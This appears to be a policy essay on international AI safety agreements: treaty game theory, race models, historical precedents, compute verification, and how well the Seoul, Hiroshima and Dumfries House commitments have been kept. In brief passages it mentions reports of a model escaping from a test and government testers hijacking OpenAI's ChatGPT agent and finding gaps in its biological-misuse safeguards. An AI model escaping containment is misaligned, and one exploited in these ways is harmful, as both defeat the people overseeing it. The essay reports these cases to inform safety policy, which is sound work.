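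Smaller countries can be less free to withhold consent. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, one way to encourage participation would be to make access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining a scheme of frontier regulation. If governments imposed that condition on one another, a country that imports its chips could hardly refuse to join. The United States would be applying this pressure rather than facing it, because its companies design most of the best chips.

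Americans have a better complaint about the EU, whose laws affect people who never voted for them. Batikas and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, even websites that served audiences outside Europe and were not bound by the law reduced their connections to technology suppliers. But since the United States has no vote on EU laws, this is a reason for it to help write a common standard.

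A common standard could also be cheaper for developers, because one that sells in 50 countries could pass a single test instead of 50. The Trump administration accepts this reasoning at home, where it wants one national framework for AI instead of many state laws. Similarly, 57 per cent of the European companies in the Commission's survey foresaw problems from having several bodies enforce the AI Act. But a badly designed test would then be used everywhere, and governments could not learn from comparing different approaches.

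Self-determination is an argument only against international rules. A government can reject a global regulator and still pass strict laws of its own, as California has done within the United States. And if only Americans may decide what American developers do, people in other countries bear part of the risk without a vote, which is the same complaint Kratsios makes about global governance. Australians, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that entered their health statistics service.

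## Can an agreement work if a leading AI power stays out?

An agreement on AI safety can help its members even if a leading AI power stays out, but it cannot directly limit what that power's companies build. Decades of economic research, mostly on environmental treaties, suggest that voluntary agreements tend to either have few members or require little of them, and that a very powerful state stays out mainly because it doubts the danger or fears the cost. Members can try to change that judgement or make staying out more expensive.

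### Why voluntary agreements stay small

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or remain in one. The economist Scott Barrett therefore asked, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), what agreements can achieve when they depend only on their members' self-interest. The example below uses the simple arithmetic of his later paper, *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998).

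Suppose ten equal states can each make an effort on AI safety, such as testing every frontier model before release. The effort costs a state 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, because a dangerous model can do damage anywhere.

| States making the effort | Gain for each of them | Gain for each state outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
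| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 7.5 | No state is outside |

A state that acts alone loses 1.5, so none does. Three acting together gain 0.5 each, and their agreement is stable. If one left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth state has no such reason to join, because it gets 3 by staying outside and would get only 1.5 as a member. If all ten acted, each would gain 7.5, but any one of them could get 9 by dropping out while the others continued.

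The stable group is the smallest one whose benefits cover its members' costs. If the effort cost 9.5, that group would be all ten states. All ten would join because the agreement would collapse if any one of them stayed out, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, calls it "depressing" that states often find it hardest to cooperate when they have most to gain.

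*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) reviews a version in which members also choose how much effort to make. Each member does more as the group grows, because it takes account of more partners, but this makes leaving more tempting. Under the usual assumptions about costs, the largest stable group again has three members. Real treaties are often much bigger, which economists call a paradox. Harstad's explanations include payments to reluctant states, sanctions on outsiders, and states' fear that others will follow them out. Members can also respond to an absence by signing only a short-term agreement and waiting for the missing state. Nobody invests much in the meantime, which makes staying away less attractive.

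### A state powerful enough to act alone

Now suppose that one of the ten states is home to much of the world's frontier AI, so its effort is worth 5 to each of them and still costs 2.5. It gains 2.5 by acting, whatever the others do. If it refuses, free riding cannot be the reason. It must believe that the effort is worth less than 2.5 to itself or costs more than 5.

American objections fit this pattern. Trump's word "hoax" and Kratsios's phrase "speculative risks" suggest that they consider the danger small, and the fear of handing China the lead reflects a belief that an agreement would have serious disadvantages.

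More signatures from other countries would therefore not persuade Washington to join, and neither would accusing the United States of leaving the work to others. Better evidence of the danger might, as might cheaper ways to make models safe or a limit that also bound China.

The example leaves out that a government may listen more to the industry that would bear the cost than to the public that would benefit, or may exaggerate its doubts to win better terms. It also assumes that each state's effort adds to everyone's safety, which isn't true of some AI dangers. If one careless laboratory is enough to cause a disaster, nine careful states may gain very little while the tenth stays out.

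### Many members or demanding terms

Negotiators can attract more members by asking less of each. In the example, three states making the full effort produce a combined gain of 22.5, nearly all of which goes to the seven outsiders. If all ten signed a weaker agreement, they could produce the same gain with each making three tenths of the full effort. If each made only a twentieth, the combined gain would be 3.75.

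Barrett thinks a "broad but shallow" treaty makes most sense when the total cost falls as more states share the work, as it does for climate change. Adding states lowers the cost less for frontier AI, because a state without a frontier developer can do little of the work that OpenAI or DeepSeek would have to do.

A treaty can also look successful because it requires little. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must get states to join, comply and substantially change their behaviour, all at once. Nearly every state belongs to the UN's 1992 climate convention and compliance is perfect, but the convention does not require anyone to cut emissions. The New Delhi summit declaration similarly had broad support but did not require states to change their behaviour substantially.

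Stricter treaties do not always attract fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect on membership. Offers of financial or technical help and procedures for settling disputes both raised membership substantially.

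These results suggest that a government drafting an AI agreement should not give up verification just to gain members, and should offer something to lower-income countries that want computing power and training. But the study covers only completed treaties, so it leaves out talks that failed because the terms were too strict. It also counts ratifications, though the absence of the United States would matter far more for AI than that of almost any other country.

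### When rivals race

In Barrett's model, a state that neglects safety gains only the money it saves, but in a race it might also win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

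Two other numbers matter. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability is random, between 0 and some maximum, and a higher maximum means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Putting numbers into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
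|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Knowing the teams' capabilities can make it more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. In the first case, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. In the third case, however, where skill and enmity both count for less, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own, though knowing no one's is still safest.

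Governments that want more openness about AI should therefore think about what they disclose. Test scores showing that two countries are nearly level could make both hurry. Reports of a model escaping from a test, by contrast, mainly give information about the danger, which might raise a government's estimate of the risk. But keeping capabilities secret makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Total ignorance of rivals' capabilities is also unrealistic when companies advertise their models' scores. Real developers also release one model after another instead of racing to a single finish.

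*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that can each pause work on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, or race to build it, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause without a treaty if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear the other's victory more. Between these extremes, the states may be willing to pause only if each trusts the other to do the same. Alternatively, the leader may pause while the weaker state takes the opportunity to race, which is the outcome American officials fear most.

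The model supports the earlier point about persuasion, because its results depend on how bad each government believes a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and experts' statements as signs that worry is growing, but these are weak evidence about governments, which do not always share the public's fears. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

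### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to cut CFCs and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, provides the best real example of a state powerful enough to act alone. The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the 1970s. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces the American government's estimates that carrying out the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it a net gain of $1,352 billion even if no other country took part. If others joined, the estimated net gain rose to $3,554 billion.

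As the theory predicts, the Americans moved early, banning most CFC aerosols in 1978, while European governments resisted for years. Britain was especially reluctant because it exported CFCs and had a large producer to protect. Opponents on both sides of the Atlantic, including an executive of DuPont, the largest producer, called the science speculative. Then scientists found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which raised estimates of the danger, and American companies made progress on substitutes, which lowered the cost of replacing CFCs. DuPont then supported international limits.

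The United States could not have protected the ozone layer for long by acting alone. According to Sunstein, officials expected half the layer to be gone by 2100 without controls, and 49 per cent if only the United States acted, because other countries' emissions would grow. Under the Montreal Protocol, they expected a loss of about 1 per cent. A country with a temporary lead in AI has a similar reason to want common rules before others catch up.

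The protocol also gave reluctant states reasons to join. Rich members pay poorer ones to comply, and members may not trade the banned chemicals with non-members. By 2008, Barrett wrote, nobody had needed to impose the trade ban. The threat was credible because members would have had their own interest in enforcing it, since production would otherwise have moved to non-members.

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies produce it, its harms can cross borders, and some of the damage may be irreversible. But scientists could measure the loss of ozone, and CFCs gave no country military power. DuPont could also sell a replacement, whereas an AI company has no safe substitute that does everything a more capable model would do.

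### Kyoto, landmines and nuclear weapons

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to cut industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent on average. The United States never ratified it. American officials expected the cuts to be expensive and bring the country little benefit, so the refusal also fits the theory.

The United States' absence weakened the Kyoto Protocol for everyone else. Canada and Japan worried that industry would move to countries without limits, and they insisted on more generous credit for forests before ratifying. Canada still missed its target by a wide margin and announced its withdrawal in 2011. The penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period, but each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could ask for an easy one. Europe had tried making its own efforts conditional on other rich countries doing the same, but they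 rejected its proposals for a shared carbon tax in 1992 and for deeper cuts in 1997.

The Kyoto Protocol is a worrying precedent for AI because in both cases governments fear losing business to rivals that accept no limits. The main difference is that every country emits greenhouse gases, while an agreement between a handful of governments could cover nearly all frontier AI.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that states can make progress without some major powers. Canada and a coalition of campaigners took the negotiations outside the UN's disarmament conference, where a single government could block them. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, China, Russia and India did not. Members have destroyed tens of millions of mines.

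The landmine ban could succeed without the great powers because each member's promise protects people on its own territory, even if no one else signs. Most governments have no frontier models to give up, so a similar promise from them about AI would remove little of the danger. The landmine treaty has also proved fragile. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. Governments that came to see frontier AI as essential to their defence might abandon an AI agreement in the same way.

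The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 worked for more than two decades without China and France, two of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. Both joined in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union had supported the treaty from the start, and it let them keep their weapons while other members promised not to acquire any. Four countries have since developed nuclear weapons outside it, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

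Advanced chips are a little like enriched uranium, since they are scarce, hard to make and possible to track. A trained model is quite different, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. The bigger difference is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI safety agreement would have to restrict the countries furthest ahead.

### Rules for market access

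A group of governments could ban the sale of models that fail a common safety test. The European Union already has the legal power to restrict models on its own market, but a developer would stand to lose more customers under a shared rule.

Economic pressure has changed American policy before. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization found illegal. The EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to take effect. But the EU was enforcing rules that the United States had accepted and wanted to keep. The United States has accepted no comparable rules on AI and could retaliate against similar pressure.

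Barrett warns that sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat to impose them less credible. Excluding the best American models would hurt European companies and hospitals that use them. It would help European developers such as Mistral, so the threat has some credibility, but governments would probably carry it out only against a clearly dangerous model. Market rules also work poorly for models that a company uses internally and never sells, which may include its most capable ones.

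### A club of middle powers

Middle powers have more influence over AI hardware than over the models. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) argues that middle powers should build small partnerships around complementary strengths like these. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise says middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not try to become self-sufficient.

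Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, have proposed a much bolder plan in which middle powers would form a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. It would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's economy and population. Countries that broke its limits would face export controls, then sanctions and finally economic isolation. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan as honest about what success would take, which he says includes threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. He sees no way the American government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

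Leicht is probably right about a confrontation of this kind. Many middle powers rely on the United States for defence, and Washington could pressure them one at a time. The coalition would also need to act before its members depended too heavily on American models, and at that point the public evidence of danger might still be too weak to justify such sacrifices.

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that US allies bargain instead. The United States needs their help to stay ahead of China, so they could ask for something in return. Forethought's main concern is that middle powers will otherwise be left far behind economically, but allies could also ask for access to test results or early warning of incidents. Washington might accept this more readily, since it already prefers agreements with chosen partners. But helping one side win could make the other hurry, which is the danger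 in the race model.

A more modest approach, which the NUS Asia Research Institute in Singapore recommends in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, is for middle powers to join as many AI safety groupings as possible and keep trying to bring in both superpowers. This requires little of them, and they can already build on the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. It would mainly prepare governments for a later agreement rather than limit any frontier model now.

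### Narrow bilateral deals

Two countries can enforce an agreement more easily than ten. If one breaks a promise, the other can retaliate directly, and both know they will have to deal with each other again. Barrett explains that this reciprocity can fail among three or more countries, because they may choose to renegotiate instead of carrying out a punishment that also hurts them. Since the United States and China build most frontier AI, a deal between them could do more than an agreement signed by a hundred countries.

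Their incident channel is a small start. The two governments could add other narrow subjects, such as protecting models from theft by terrorists or stopping AI from helping people make biological weapons. Barrett similarly recommended separate climate agreements for different gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suits it. The Montreal Protocol also began with a limited set of chemicals, and by 1998 governments had strengthened or adjusted it seven times.

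The weakness of this route is that other countries have no say. Two governments could agree to protect each other from accidents while accepting risks to everyone else, or use a shared limit to keep competitors from catching up. Middle powers could reduce this problem by making their own deals with each superpower on the same subjects and asking for the same definitions.

### Verification of computing power

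Any limit on frontier AI needs a way to check that developers comply. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, so inspectors could in principle record where the chips are and check how companies use them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. The draft relies heavily on checks that let countries verify compliance even if they distrust each other. As a last resort, it would also allow targeted cyber and military operations against places where someone was building superintelligence.

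MIRI argues that the draft treaty could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. But the draft depends on the United States and China, which would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Only countries without large supplies of chips could safely stay out. Using force against a data centre would be dangerous even in a small state, and in a nuclear power it could start a catastrophic war.

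Without the United States, the other suppliers could still restrict new chips and machines, but they could not inspect the data centres that American companies already run. They would also have to withstand American pressure, and Taiwan in particular depends on American support against China.

Middle powers can still do some of the preparation for a later agreement. They could require large data centres in their territory to report their chips, and invite outside engineers to test whether inspectors can confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without seeing the model. Keeping the model hidden would also help with the problem Armstrong and colleagues identified, because a rival would learn that a developer had kept its promise without learning how far it had progressed. If the methods worked, a later agreement would be cheaper and less intrusive for the United States and China to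 join.

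## Have governments and companies kept the commitments already made?

Companies and governments have mostly kept the easy promises. Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 have published a plan for managing severe risks, but few have clearly specified when they would stop building or releasing a model. Governments have maintained their network of testing institutes and their joint scientific report, though the United States declined to back the report's latest edition. Even a good record may not show that the commitments changed behavior, because people often promise to do what they already planned.

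### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their main promises. The companies said they would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also said they would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

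They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the summit opened.

Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework by the deadline, though xAI's was only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that graded the sixteen, found that six had carried out every part of the promise. Even so, the highest grade was Anthropic's B−, because the thresholds in all the frameworks were vague. Six companies got an F.

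The total has hardly changed since. In September 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, still listed twelve published frameworks in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Nvidia and Magic. Six signatories have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices.

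Mistral's absence is awkward because it also signed the Paris Declaration. But it signed the EU's code of practice too, which requires companies to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, so officials there may have read a plan that Mistral has not published.

### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. A company got 0 per cent for a criterion it did not mention, 25 for a partial answer with few details, and 100 for an exemplary answer. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18.

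The researchers, who work for the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, so these figures do not mean that companies kept 18 per cent of their promises. It is more useful to compare a company with what other AI companies already do. A company that copied its rivals' best answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third.

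The table sets the Seoul promises beside the scores that bear on them most directly.

| Promise | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Seven of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on how often they would test |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept |
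| Explain what happens at a threshold | Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent on how they decide whether to go ahead |
| Stop if they cannot reduce the risk | Eight of the 12 scored 25 per cent or less |

The companies have described who decides whether to proceed with a model much more clearly than what would make them stop. Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not be covered. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

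A written framework is also weak evidence of what happens inside a company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their own rules. xAI had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Anthropic and G42 have promised to let outside reviewers check their compliance. The review of Anthropic covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures made its models safe.

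### How companies revised their promises

Companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the existing commitments that changed in substance, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

That figure leaves out new commitments, of which there were 173. If each of these counts as a strengthening, companies strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened or removed 230. Meta alone added 57 in its 2026 revision, and Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more than it weakened. The frameworks have grown longer as well as looser. What matters more is which promises the companies loosened, and several were among the most demanding:

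- **Anthropic** promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to pause if its ability to build models outran its safety procedures. The version of October 2024 instead had it "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In February 2026 it dropped its remaining promises to pause regardless of what rivals did.
- **OpenAI** now allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them.
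- **Google DeepMind** had set one threshold at a model that sped up AI research, for example, to twice its recent rate. It removed the number.
- **xAI** replaced a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it might give some outsiders fuller versions of its publications.

Some of these changes may be sensible. A company that learns that a threshold measures the wrong thing ought to change it, and Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its commitment to pause alone. But readers often cannot tell that a promise has changed. Zhu found that companies, in their own accounts of their revisions, did not clearly identify 64 per cent of the substantive changes, and missed 30 per cent even on a generous reading. By the stricter test, they left out 70 per cent of the weakened commitments and 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. xAI published no account of its revisions.

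Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, the percentages changed by a few points and the pattern stayed the same. The examples are easier to trust than the percentages because anyone can check them by comparing the two texts.

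The Seoul promises have acquired some legal force. California's 2025 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and requires the developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing it. The EU's code also requires a changelog. Zhu points out that a company can satisfy either rule with a general explanation, and proposes requiring companies to list every commitment they have changed and say whether each change strengthens or weakens it. Without this requirement, a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less.

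### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models inside and outside the company, reporting publicly on their limits and securing them against theft. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies can describe how they apply the code. Its seven sections cover subjects such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and labels for AI-generated content.

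Twenty organisations had reported by the time of the OECD's first analysis in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Several large Japanese companies took part, as expected, since Japan started the process. A preparatory school also reported, so readers can learn little about frontier AI from the number of reports.

The reports have made companies' answers easier to compare because every company gets the same questions, but those questions are mostly about procedures. A company can say that it hires outside testers without naming them, giving their results or mentioning a model that failed. It can also describe how it handles incidents without listing any. The OECD does not verify the answers, so a careless company may look better than a careful one if its answers are more polished.

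Reports on the Seoul promises had the same problem. At the Paris summit, Lisa Soder, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the companies' newly published assessments were not proving particularly useful, MLex reported. Other speakers complained that overlapping voluntary schemes made work for developers without clearly informing the public.

### Scoring governments

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto runs the best-known attempt to measure whether governments keep such promises. After each G7 summit, its researchers choose a sample of the leaders' promises, sometimes including ones on AI, and check whether each member acts on them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite.

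The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2. Suppose that, on an AI promise, five of the eight members (the seven countries and the EU) get +1, two get 0 and one gets −1. The average is 0.5, which the group would report as 75 per cent. But a promise would score 50 per cent whether every member made half an effort or half the members kept it and half ignored it. For frontier AI these are very different results, particularly if the United States is among the members that ignored the promise.

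The method also rewards vague promises. Leaders who promise to "advance discussions" on AI may earn full marks for a single conference, while a government that promised binding tests and passed half the necessary law would score 0. The researchers also record whether a government acted after making a promise, which does not show that it acted because of the promise.

The summit texts contain fewer promises that can be checked. At Bletchley Park, governments agreed to meet again and to support safety research, and they did both. In Seoul, ministers set a more demanding aim, to have proposals on risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement did not mention it.

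### The network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. Four leading developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test models before release, but three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access to models improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

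In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to an international network of institutes. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not founding members.

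The network's members have run joint tests, partly to find out whether laboratories in different countries get the same results. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change a model's score. In the second, led by Singapore and Japan, testers examined two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025, nine members, not including the United States, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity weaknesses.

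In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had already done. Britain took over as coordinator. The ten founding members, including the United States, remained.

Technical cooperation has continued in a reduced form despite the American refusal of global governance, most strongly between Britain and the United States. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that American government testers had found a way to take over its ChatGPT agent, that it had fixed the flaw within one business day, and that British testers had found more than a dozen weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Such testing suits the Trump administration because it finds specific faults and lets each government decide what to do about them.

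The network has limited value as a commitment because no member has promised to keep a model off the market if it fails a joint test, or even to take part in the next one. It gives governments a common way to measure danger, which they would need for any stricter agreement, but it doesn't oblige them to reach one.

### The scientific report

The governments at Bletchley Park also backed a regular scientific review of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, appeared in February 2026 with the support of more than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU. The United States had backed the first edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, *Time* reported.

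Backing the report commits a government to little. Governments nominate experts to a panel that advises the writers, but the writers remain responsible for the text. A government can support the report without accepting all its findings or changing any policy. The American withdrawal is informative because the administration gave up something that had required almost nothing of it. For the same reason, China's support is weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own companies, although it did agree to a description of severe risks that it had avoided when it did not join the Seoul ministers' statement.

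### Why a good record can mislead

*Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, a 1996 paper by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues that states' high compliance with treaties may reflect which treaties they choose to sign. If they mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway, they will comply with nearly all of them, and their record will not show how they would treat a demanding treaty. The paper was a reply to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties even though nobody punishes them for breaking one. Those scholars had concluded that enforcement mattered little, and that most failures came from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill.

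Compliance rates don't measure the depth of an agreement, meaning how far it changes behaviour from what would have happened without it. Suppose ten companies each test a new model for two weeks before release. If they all promise to test for two weeks, compliance is 100 per cent and nothing changes. If they promise six weeks, and five do it while the others carry on as before, compliance is only 50 per cent, but the second promise does more good because the average test now lasts four weeks.

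Deeper agreements are also more tempting to break. A company gains little by breaking the two-week promise, but breaking the six-week promise gets it to market a month before its rivals. Downs and his colleagues therefore expected deeper agreements to need stronger punishments.

Companies have kept the Seoul promise to publish a framework better than any other clause. The selection problem partly explains this, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind released its first version days before the summit, so these three promised something they had already done. The other companies are better evidence that the promise mattered. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published in the week or so before the Paris deadline, so the deadline probably had an effect.

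Signing the commitments made no visible difference in China. Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but published no framework, and neither did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. The comparison covers only five companies, and Chinese developers have made similar safety promises at home, but it suggests that signing mattered most where journalists, employees and legislators were likely to ask about it.

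Some failures to publish don't fit the theory, since publishing a document takes little effort. Inflection AI had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed, and may have had no frontier model left to write about. Its case is closer to the explanation that Downs and his colleagues argued against, that people break promises because they lack the means to keep them.

Companies have the weakest record on the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control. This promise demands by far the most of them, because a company that keeps it might have to stop for months while competitors continue. Few companies wrote a firm version into their frameworks, and Anthropic, which had the strongest one, withdrew its promise to pause alone. Nobody has shown that a company released a model above its own threshold, but companies set and revise their own thresholds,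 so they can usually avoid such a breach. OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 shows that a developer will stop for days after an accident, but the Seoul promise could require it to stop before any accident, for as long as the danger lasted.

Commitments that require little change can still be useful. They make it harder to quietly abandon a good practice, and they give legislators a text to build on, as the laws in California and Europe show. But the number of commitments kept is weak evidence of how companies or governments would behave if keeping one went against their interests.

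### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge raises the same problem. On December 4, 2026, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private discussions of international affairs, published ten principles that grew out of a September meeting between King Charles III and AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part in the work, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

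It is unclear whether any company has promised to follow the 10 rules. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the companies signatories, but Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reported that there is no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. The foundation describes people from the companies as participants and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". No government has made any commitment under the rules.

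Some of the principles cannot be broken. The first, for example, is the opinion that AI is "an essential engine of human progress". Others are closer to promises about conduct, and it is possible to say what keeping them would involve.

| Principle | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|
| "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" | The company names a model it delayed and the test result that made it do so |
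| Humans make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom | Its contracts forbid customers to leave these decisions to a model, and it cuts off those who do |
| AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" | It lets outsiders choose some tests in advance and publishes the results, including failures |
| AI's benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | It publishes the electricity, water and land each data centre uses, and what local people get in return |

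A new ethics page or another framework that repeatedly qualifies its commitments with "may" and "as appropriate" would not be enough. A practice the company adopted before December 2026 would not be enough either, since counting it would repeat the mistake of including what would have happened anyway.

Stuart Russell said companies could not carry on as if they get to decide what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings, according to The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who welcomed the Dumfries House Principles, gave a more exact measure than any they contain. He said that "an order of magnitude more resources and talent" should go into safety and security research, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If Google DeepMind published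 its 2026 spending on that research, anyone could check in later years whether the spending had grown tenfold.
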